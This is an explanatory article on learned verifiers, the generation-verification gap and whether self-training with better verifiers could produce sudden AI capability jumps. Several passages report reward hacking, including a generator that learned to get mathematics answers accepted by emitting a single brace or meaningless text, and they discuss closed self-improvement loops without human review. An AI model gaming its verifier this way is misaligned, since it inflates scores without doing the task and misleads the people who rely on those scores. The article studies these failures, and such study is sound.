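# Learned verifiers and the possibility of sudden capability jumps in self-improving AI

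## The argument from cheap checking to a sudden jump in AI capability

A verifier is anything that judges the quality of a piece of work. A test suite that runs a program and reports its failures is a verifier, and so is a teacher with a marking scheme. A learned verifier is a trained model, so its judgements can be wrong. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use verifiers to decide which of a model's outputs training should make more likely, so the quality of the verifier limits what the model can learn. Some forecasters conclude that AI systems that learn from their own output are held back mainly by a lack of easy, reliable checking. On that view, a good enough learned verifier could cause a sudden jump in capability.

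### How a model learns from a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It is usually trained later with reinforcement learning, in which the model, called the generator in this role, attempts a task many times and a verifier scores each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

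*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such procedure. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a fixed program rewards each answer for being correct and for following the required format. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. During this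 training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without human-written solutions to imitate.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns a reward when a programmatic verifier, a fixed program that checks work, accepts its output. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models. The paper's training gave ten points for a correct answer and none for anything else, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with stored answers and half instructions whose constraints a program could check. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, called RLVR the major new stage that developers added to model training in 2025.

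Mathematics and code suit the method because a program can check whether an answer is right. It can compare a final number with the stored answer, or compile the code and run it against test cases, and persuasive wording can't change the result. Creative writing can't be checked this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained its previous model using rules for mathematics and programming problems and a learned reward model for creative writing. For the reasoning training of R1, the company left out learned reward models because it had observed that they were vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the verifier's score without doing the task better. A later stage used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking.

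### Programmatic and learned verifiers

A programmatic verifier can check a program that sorts lists by generating ten thousand random lists, running the program on each, and confirming that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. This takes seconds and requires no understanding of how the program works.

Even so, tests measure only part of quality. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) studied AI agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of thin test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. Tests can also be too strict. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid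 solutions.

No such program exists for the research proposal. Carrying out the project might take months, and a failure could still be due to bad luck or clumsy execution rather than a bad proposal. A learned verifier can score the proposal in seconds, perhaps with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a model scores one by one. The score depends on patterns in the judgements the verifier learned from, and a bad proposal can have the patterns that lead to a high score.

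How much this matters depends on the false acceptance rate, the share of bad work that a verifier accepts as good. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is excellent, and the verifier always accepts it but also accepts 1% of the others. It will accept about eleven proposals, ten of them bad. The rarer good work is, the lower the false acceptance rate has to be. This makes learned verifiers harder to use at the edge of what a generator can do, where good work is rare.

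Whether a program can check a task depends less on the task's subject than on the information available. With an answer key (a stored correct answer or reference solution), a program can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem just by comparing the two. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without a key, checking the bare answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the verifier has to reconstruct the derivation.

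### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei generalized observations like these into the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties, which the two examples satisfy to very different degrees.

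| Property | Meaning | Sorting program | Research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Experts disagree |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | Yes | Months, if the check is the project itself |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through at once | Yes | Each needs staff and equipment |
| Low noise | The verdict tracks real quality closely | Yes, with enough tests | Good ideas can fail by chance |
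| Continuous reward | Solutions can be ranked, beyond pass or fail | Share of tests passed, or speed | A rough ranking at best |

Wei uses "proportional" figuratively, since he offers no unit of verifiability. He reasons that fast, low-noise checks allow many training updates, each carrying a lot of signal. As evidence, he notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Karpathy, in another passage that Willison reproduces, gives a shorter list: a system can practice a task if it can reset the task, easily attempt it many times, and receive an automatic reward. Resetting is a substantive addition to Wei's list, because much work outside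 a computer allows only one attempt.

Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by guessing and checking, is Wei's main example of what a task with all five properties makes possible. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of test cases, every later check takes little effort. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it faster to check whether a named person is one, but obscure players still have to be looked up. Training a verifier is a similar kind of preparation, but unlike an answer key, a trained verifier can become less accurate when a generator trains against it.

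For other tasks, checking a proposal takes more work than making it. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Many scientific hypotheses also take much longer to test than to propose. A learned verifier could judge the diet quickly, but it would be predicting the result of the trial, and its prediction would need checking too.

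### Closed loops

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on" the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result or a reward model scores the work, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates and judges its own work, then learns from it without human review in each round, so only the verifier can keep a bad update out of the next round. Nearly all the surveyed work keeps a human on the loop.

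Forecasters care most about a closed loop around AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the same date at a little under 30%. An AI system running such a loop would have to judge research, where automatic signals are weakest. In Anthropic's account of recursive self-improvement, which frames the survey, the remaining bottleneck is choosing which problems matter.

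### The argument in five premises

The route from a better verifier to a sudden jump has five steps, and different authors defend different parts of it.

1. Checking is the binding limit on self-improvement.
2. A learned verifier can lift that limit for tasks that nobody can now check cheaply.
3. The verifier stays accurate while a generator trains against it.
4. The gains feed into the next verifier.
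5. The resulting change is fast compared with earlier progress.

The argument assumes that checking is the binding limit on self-improvement, meaning that loosening this limit alone would speed things up. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) states as a law that verification, not capability, sets the frontier. Across 22 domains, it finds that checkability still predicts where self-improvement works after controlling for capability, while capability has no significant effect after controlling for checkability. According to Redwood Research, easy checks help developers train a model and later help the model do its work, because an agent can write tests and keep correcting itself against them. Redwood estimates that by March 2026 agents could, half the time, complete easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks needed few new ideas. Judgement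 in harder-to-check work was improving substantially more slowly.

Even if AI has progressed most in domains where work is easy to check, that correlation doesn't show that checking caused the progress, because those domains differ in other ways. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the training text for code is the work itself, whereas for most jobs it is commentary on the work. Abundant data could therefore explain part of AI's success in programming. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that the remaining long-run doubt concerns tasks nobody can verify, but that skills already carry over substantially from checkable tasks to the rest. If so, difficulty in checking limits AI less than the argument assumes, and a new verifier would add less capability.

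The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change only the verifier in the loop. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on extrapolating bit sequences. Training on self-generated evidence left external accuracy nearly flat, while two loops with independent verification ended about 0.45 and 0.46 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the value of an outside check but doesn't show whether a trained model could provide one.

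**Learned verifiers for tasks without a ready-made check.** According to *Veritas*, a task without a verifier cannot enter the loop until someone writes one, which is slow and expensive. Its system generates verifiers automatically, and on four benchmarks they agreed with the official verdicts better than the verifiers from seven plainer systems did. But those benchmarks already had official verdicts. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), which calls the verifier the shared bottleneck of training-time and test-time improvement, also uses reference solutions to help train its verifier. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more often from widening the set of tasks on which a system can have a solution accepted at all, and the premise depends on the latter. Evidence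 for it would come from tasks without an answer key, where researchers compare the verifier's judgements with slower, more trustworthy checks such as expert panels or completed experiments.

Reed doubts that any amount of training inside a data centre would be enough. Whether a product is good depends on customers' preferences, and that information does not exist until somebody offers them the product. A system trained only inside a data centre would get better at its own tests and little else.

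**Survival under training.** A verifier that is accurate on ordinary work can still fail once a generator has had thousands of chances to find its mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tracked this in mathematical reasoning, with GPT-4o as an independent judge. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from a small trained verifier diverged from the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments. The generator had learned to get answers accepted by using a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text. Accuracy on a fixed test set would not reveal this weakness. Testing this premise requires a long training run that measures quality separately from the verifier's score.

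Wu and Raghunathan propose a cycle in which better verifiers train better generators, whose harder attempts then train better verifiers. Their experiment ran only one round of generator training and kept the verifier frozen, so it did not test whether gains compound. The total gain depends on how much each round adds compared with the last. If the first round adds 10 units and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes 20. If each round adds at least as much as the last, the total has no such ceiling. Only experiments that retrain the verifier over many rounds can tell these cases apart. They need a measure from outside the loop, because the loop's own score also rises when it starts accepting worse answers.

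**Speed.** The first four premises could be true even if progress were slow and steady. If verifiers improve a little each year and extend to one kind of task after another, the limit lifts gradually. A sudden jump requires either that checking quickly become reliable across many tasks, or that generators already have a large amount of ability that poor checking keeps out of reach. The second possibility is one reason for interest in the generation-verification gap, which is the improvement a model gets when its outputs are filtered or reweighted by its own judgements of them. Historical cases in which checking became easy are relevant to this premise, as are growth models that estimate how much faster research would go.

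A single jump could happen without the fourth premise if one good verifier let an AI system use abilities it already had but wasn't using, and improvement then stopped. Lasting acceleration requires that premise or some other source of repeated gains.

### Four meanings of "discontinuity"

A *level jump* is a one-time leap in capability far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such a leap by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. A 2007 jump in computer chess equaled a bit over five years. Leaps of more than about ten years seem rare in any technology, and the researchers had verified around five such leaps.

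A *rate change* is a lasting change in the speed of progress without a sudden jump in level. AI Impacts observes that a feedback loop in AI research would strictly be a rate change, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though fast enough growth would look much like a jump to people living through it. The research group Forethought argues that shortages of training data would slow this acceleration without stopping it. Even if every step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each can still be shorter than the one before.

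*A threshold effect* comes from the metric. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 1% of attempts; at 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Someone who counts only finished tasks sees an ability appear from almost nothing, although the underlying skill rose smoothly. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes 12 models from three years of development attempting the same research-reproduction task. The ability had seemed sudden, but measuring partial progress showed a predictable trend. The earliest models fell so far short that no automatic check could have told one attempt from another, and an observer at the time might have concluded that nobody could verify the task. The post also warns that ability in hard-to-check work such as research ideas may be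 building up unseen in this way.

*A public surprise* depends on how much of AI progress the public can see. Reed describes, and rejects, a scenario in which AI systems improve almost entirely inside data centres and then surprise the rest of the world. If a company's internal models improved at a constant pace for a year and it released nothing until the end, the public would see twelve months of progress in a day, but the company would have recorded no jump.

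## Theory: how much a system can gain from its own verifier

Training a model on its own grades of its answers can help, even though those grades add no new information about the world. The usual explanation is that models often judge answers more reliably than they produce them. Theorists have defined this gap, measured it, and modelled what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own grades. Their results bear on how much a better verifier could improve a model and whether the improvement would be sudden.

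### The formal gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give the generation-verification gap a formula, which also covers cases where the verifier and the generator are different models. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers from generator f. A verifier g scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to 1, gives a new distribution f′. The gap is:

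gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f)

A pass-or-fail verifier gives rejected answers a weight of zero. The paper's example is a question about how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. A model writes five answers and gets three right, for an accuracy of 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones, so the accuracy of the accepted answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. Filtering helped even though two of the verifier's five verdicts were wrong, because it accepted two-thirds of the correct answers and only half of the wrong ones.

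A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good its verifier is. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question. In the babysitting example, the gain is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is about 17%.

The gap measures the gain from filtering, which the generator keeps only if it learns to reproduce the filtered answers. The generator improves by at least the gap minus whatever part of the gain is lost in training. The answers must also differ, since a verifier can't gain anything by choosing among identical ones.

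### Where models gain from their own judgement

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two sets of mathematics problems and judged each answer once. The smallest models mostly gained nothing, even when they answered a fair share of the questions correctly. In larger models the result depended on the method of judging. When a model reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in initial training. Each tenfold increase in compute would therefore add about the same number of points to the relative gap. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

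These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the slope may not hold for current systems. But a steady rise with the logarithm of compute is consistent with gradual progress, with no sign of a point where self-judgement suddenly becomes much more useful.

The researchers also used different models to generate and to verify. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on school mathematics. The verifier's score was the probability it gave to the word "Correct". Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

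| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The largest model, used as a verifier, raised the smallest generator's accuracy by 25 points but its own by only 2.4. The smallest verifier made the largest generator worse. This is partly because strong generators have less room to improve, but according to Song and colleagues, strong generators' errors are also harder to spot. A fixed verifier therefore becomes less useful as the generator improves.

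The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but filtering changed their accuracy by less than one point. The researchers argue that a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest of the four models gained from checking completed grids, even though the check is simple. Its accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. The researchers suggest that the check still takes some reasoning, and that pretraining text contains many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku.

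Of the tasks measured, Sudoku comes closest to showing self-improvement appear suddenly. Only the largest models, such as Qwen-2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, gained noticeably. But the Qwen-2 results can't show how abruptly the gain appears, because the researchers tested no Qwen-2 model between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

Later work did find a gap for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap. A computational gap exists where a solution is harder to find than to check, and an aesthetic gap where a model prefers work of higher quality than it can produce. A factual gap is the difference between a model's ability to recognise an answer and its ability to recall it. To study how factual gaps arise, the researchers invented facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open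 models on paraphrases of them.

The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When they changed the answer to a fact, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A verifier with outdated knowledge can thus pass bad work that the same model would no longer generate.

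Deployed models showed a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of basketball scores from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change the overall accuracy of recall or recognition.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why one found a gap for facts and the other didn't. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model filter its own. A model that never generates the correct answer gains nothing from being able to recognise it. The gap also exists only for half-learned facts, because a model with too little exposure to a fact can neither recall nor recognise it, and one with enough exposure can do both. Self-training could at best recover these half-learned facts, not supply facts missing from the training data.

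### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve without new information by learning to use knowledge it already has with less computation. A language model writes an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. It can easily calculate how probable it finds a complete answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be computationally intractable. A practical substitute, which they call sharpening, is to sample many answers, keep the one that scores best, and train the model on the winners. The model can then produce in one attempt an answer that previously took many.

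In the simplest version, the verifier is the model's own probability for the whole answer. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the standard method of picking the most likely next word at each step.

In the reinforcement learning version of sharpening, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If one answer is originally twice as likely as another, it becomes four times as likely with β = 1 and about 2,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. However much the probabilities shift, the order of the answers stays the same, so a model that originally preferred a wrong answer becomes more confident in it.

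The number of samples that sharpening needs depends on "coverage", the probability that the original model gives to the best answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores answers needs a number of samples at least proportional to the average of 1 divided by that probability. If the best answer comes up once in 100 attempts, a search can find it with few samples, but if it comes up once in a billion, even a perfect verifier would have almost nothing to accept. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, but only when the space of possible models has a helpful structure.

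A good verifier could suddenly release unused ability only if that ability is common enough in the generator's attempts for sampling to find it.

### Whether sharpening creates new abilities

Researchers test for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training improves the score for one attempt but not for a very large number of attempts, it has mainly made solutions the model could already find more likely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes this pattern in a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, where base models caught up with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards once both had enough attempts. Training also tends to reduce the variety of answers, so some rare correct solutions can disappear.

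According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), one reason for the limit is that the model fails every attempt at problems that need a new kind of reasoning, so it learns nothing from them. As the title suggests, a possible way around this is to arrange the training problems in a curriculum.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the training does create abilities, because a model can strengthen sub-tasks it already sometimes solves and then combine them into chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. For example, if a task needs five skills and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 100,000 attempts. Once training has raised each skill to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. Someone who gave the base model 1,000 attempts would almost certainly see no successes and call this a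 new ability, but someone who gave it ten million would see about 100 and call it sharpening.

For forecasting, the practical budget matters more than whether a gain is called sharpening. Sharpening can produce large gains on tasks that combine many skills, as long as training can reward the skills separately or start with easier combinations.

The source of the verdicts matters too. An answer key or a test suite contains information that the model may lack, so the argument that self-training can't create information doesn't apply to training on them. A learned verifier can also give the generator new information if it was trained on human judgements or experimental results. Once the generator has absorbed that information, further progress depends on new data or on knowledge that the model has but can't yet use without a lot of computation.

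### Whether checking is easier than doing

The measured gaps come from problems with known answers, and researchers disagree about whether the same advantage exists on other problems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with fellow researcher Paul Christiano to this question. As Wentworth reads him, Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, so people can safely delegate difficult work to AI systems and check the results.

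Wentworth's counterexamples are ordinary household goods. He expects that close research into almost any chair, keyboard or refrigerator in his home would reveal a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He missed these flaws when he bought the products because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. For instance, a badly placed screen can cause neck pain hours later without the user connecting the two.

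He has also criticised the way people often use NP, a class of problems that includes Sudoku and many scheduling puzzles, to argue that checking is easier than solving. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the comparison shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems selected for easy checking. It doesn't cover problems like finding "the best refrigerator for me", for which nobody can write down an exact test.

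Defenders of Christiano's position reply that Wentworth describes it inaccurately and answers a different claim. They hold that checking is *easier than* doing, though it may still be hard. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator therefore counts against them only if building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the flaw. They add that a buyer can reject a product and ask for another without knowing how to make one.

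Checkers can also get help from other models. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike concedes that people would struggle to evaluate a whole codebase written by a language model. But if a second model points out a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. This doesn't help with flaws that both models miss.

Wentworth replies to his critics that a single property can make delegation fail if it is essential and hard to check. His reply concerns safety, where one undetected flaw might be disastrous. The argument for a capability jump depends on a weaker condition, because filtering helps on average whenever a verifier accepts good work more often than bad. Even so, training improves only the qualities that the verifier can detect. For example, training with a verifier that judged chairs from photographs would make the chairs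 look better but would not stop them from causing sore necks.

So the defenders' claim is enough to expect some gain from a learned verifier, but it isn't enough for a closed loop, where the absolute number of errors matters because no person removes the bad work that gets through.

### Illustration: when accepted work becomes trustworthy

A short formula gives the share of accepted work that is actually good, known as precision. Let p be the share of attempts that are good, t the share of good work that the verifier accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. Then:

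precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose 1% of attempts are good and the verifier accepts 90% of the good ones. The last column assumes a project that depends on five accepted results all being good.

| False acceptance rate | Share of accepted work that is good | Chance that five accepted results are all good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1 in 250,000 |
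| 1% | 48% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 59% |

Each tenfold cut in the false-acceptance rate multiplies the ratio of good to bad accepted work by ten. At a rate of 10%, a person would have to check everything again, but at 0.1%, a system could build on its own results for several steps, and a project that had been hopeless would usually succeed. This is the clearest theoretical route from gradually improving verifiers to a sudden change in what AI systems can do unaided.

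How sudden the jump would be depends on how fast the false acceptance rate falls. If the rate halved every year, going from 10% to 0.1% would take nearly seven years. Better generators have much the same effect as better verifiers. If 10% of attempts were good instead of 1%, a verifier with a 10% false acceptance rate would reach a precision of 50%. Moving to harder problems, where only 0.1% of attempts are good, would cancel a tenfold improvement in the verifier.

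The basketball figures for GPT 5.4 show how strongly the result depends on the task's difficulty. Suppose the model filtered its own answers with the error rates measured in that test. If half of its attempts were correct, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct, but if only 1% were correct, that share would be about 6%. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in the test and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject.

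The formula treats f as fixed, but f can rise during training, as it did when single characters were enough to fool a trained mathematics verifier. Combining verifiers can lower f, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of good work and 10% of bad work, and both must approve. Precision in the illustration rises from 8% to 45% if their errors are independent, but stays at 8% if they make exactly the same errors. Song and colleagues found only weak correlations between different ways of asking a model to judge its answers, and requiring agreement between useful methods improved the results. However, weakly correlated verdicts can still share the errors that a generator would learn to exploit.

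### How repeated self-training levels off

The precision formula describes one round of filtering. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model what happens over many rounds. They track two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after judging several candidates. Lower values are better. Both fall over time t, driven by the difference between them:

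dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b

Here α and β describe how strongly the generator and the verifier respond to training, while k and b describe how the gap drives learning. The larger the gap, the faster both improve. If α is greater than β, the generator catches up, the gap shrinks and progress slows. Solving the equations gives an exponential approach to a limit, at which the generator's total improvement is:

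αδ / (α − β)

Here δ is the part of the initial gap that training can use. It equals the initial gap minus b/k, so some of the gap may remain when improvement stops.

The equations closely matched experiments on four small models, with exponential curves explaining more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten passes through the training data. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, went from 30% to 45% accuracy on the competition problems it trained on. A better outside source raised the limit in some cases. Replacing part of the self-selected data with answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-V3 raised accuracy on those problems by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a Llama model, but left accuracy on easier problems about the same or slightly lower. Adding the outside answers early rather than late in training made little difference.

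This evidence supports a description of levelling off more than a prediction that it must happen. Sun and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, and they fit the parameters to the data rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability. On the competition problems, two of the models became more certain but less accurate after several passes.

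### Illustration: a verifier that improves with its generator

The ratio β/α is how much the verifier improves for each unit that the generator improves. If we call this feedback coefficient c and the usable initial gap g, the total gain is g/(1 − c).

Adding up the gains from each round gives the same result. In the first round, the generator closes the gap and gains g, while the verifier improves by cg, which opens a new gap of that size. Closing that gap in the second round adds cg, the third round adds c²g, and so on. The total gain approaches g/(1 − c) if c is below 1 and grows without limit if c is 1 or more. The table shows an invented case with g = 10.

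| Feedback coefficient c | Gain after ten rounds | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 159 | No limit |

When c is close to 1, small changes in c have large effects on the total. Raising c from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 100 to 200. A gradual improvement in how well verifiers learn from better generators could therefore turn a modest final gain into a very large one.

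The early rounds differ much less. The first adds 10 units whatever the value of c, and after ten rounds a loop that will eventually stop has gained 65 units, while one that never stops has gained 159. In Sun and colleagues' equations, too, the generator's initial speed doesn't depend on β, so a more responsive verifier makes improvement last longer without making it start faster. A value of c slightly above 1 would change the rate of improvement, and observers might need many rounds to distinguish it from a value slightly below 1. Improvement would feel like a jump only if c were much higher or the rounds were very short. With c = 2, ten rounds would add more than 10,000 units.

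This result depends on several assumptions. The coefficient has to stay constant, but it may not, because the easiest improvements usually come first. If the coefficient starts above 1 and later falls well below 1, growth accelerates at first and then stops. The generator also has to improve by the whole gap in each round, and the units have to measure real quality, not the verifier's own score.

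Some evidence suggests that c is well below 1 when a model relies only on its own judgement. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of different sizes. The relative gap grows with pretraining compute, but this isn't evidence of a higher c, because extra pretraining can bring in outside text and self-training does not. For c to be near 1, the verifier would probably need to keep receiving information from outside, such as experimental results or human corrections.

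### Noise and the size of each step

A loop can also fail because its updates are too noisy. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, derives a condition under which a single training step should improve a system on average:

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + 1/S_G + 1/S_V)

The term ρ measures how closely the update's direction matches real improvement, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation. η is the size of the training step, and L measures how sharply the effect of an update can change as the model's parameters change. S_G is the signal-to-noise ratio for the randomness of the generator's attempts, and S_V is the ratio for the verifier's errors. The expected benefit grows in proportion to the step size, but the possible harm from noise grows with its square.

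Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 1, ηL is 0.2 and S_G is 0.2. If the model judges itself with equally noisy verdicts, S_V is also 0.2 and the right-hand side is 1.1, so the condition fails. With an outside verifier whose S_V is 1, the right-hand side falls to 0.7 and the condition holds. Chojecki uses the term "Hallucination Barrier" for how hard it is to improve through equally noisy self-judgement, and advises developers whose training has stalled to strengthen the verifier before the generator.

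The barrier is less absolute than its name suggests. In this example, halving the step size reduces the right-hand side to 0.55, so even the self-judging model should improve, though more slowly. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and it treats generator and verifier noise the same. The advice is to work on the verifier because its noise is usually easier to reduce, for example by running code or averaging several judges.

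As a verifier becomes less noisy, the expected gain per step rises smoothly from negative to positive. Near zero, a small improvement in the verifier can turn a slowly deteriorating loop into a slowly improving one, but the difference becomes large only after many steps.

The derivation assumes that systematic bias is negligible and that the verifier's errors are unrelated to the generator's. A model that judges its own answers is likely to violate both assumptions, because a misconception that leads to a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve it. Averaging more verdicts from the same model doesn't remove this error. Chojecki also expects ρ to decline as training optimizes harder against an imperfect verifier. If ρ reaches zero, no step size satisfies the condition.

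## Experiments with verifiers trained where the right answer is known

Answer keys can correct the misconceptions that a verifier shares with its generator. Developers can train a verifier on problems with known answers, where they can tell which of its verdicts are wrong, and then use it on problems without a key. An expert's score for a proof or the output of a proof checker can also serve as the known answer. The argument about a capability jump depends on how well such a verifier performs on harder problems than those it was trained on, on the work of stronger generators, and in fields where nobody supplied answers.

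### Scoring answers and scoring steps

The simplest design is the outcome reward model, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced for school word problems in 2021. A generator attempts many problems, a program compares each final answer with the known answer, and a second model learns to predict from the written solution whether the two matched. A solution in which two mistakes cancel out therefore counts as correct, and a rejection doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

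A process reward model judges every step of a solution, so its training data needs a label for each step. For the PRM800K dataset of 2023, human annotators labelled about 800,000 steps. Math-Shepherd, from the same year, replaced the annotators with a model that completes the solution many times from a given step. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If 12 of 16 completions succeed after step 3 and none succeed after step 4, step 4 probably contains the error. This method can't label the steps of a proof, because a proof has no final answer to compare against.

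*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a proof checker instead. A Claude model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary prose and once in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check whether a step is valid. The model got one attempt and never saw the checker's output, so its mistakes were genuine. Prose steps were labelled correct up to the first step whose Lean version failed, and that step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. A second model removed proofs in which only the Lean code was at fault. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotators, and the verifier was trained on the prose alone.

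A model with 4 billion parameters initially labelled every step correctly in 48% of held-out proofs. Training on these labels raised that to 75%, while the same amount of training on PRM800K raised it to 60%. Some of the skill carried over to olympiad proofs that people had graded, where the model's balanced accuracy rose from 54% to 66% (guessing gives 50%). When the model had to pick one proof out of 16, however, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random pick. Claude Fable 5.1, with a prompt and no special training, reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on the same proofs.

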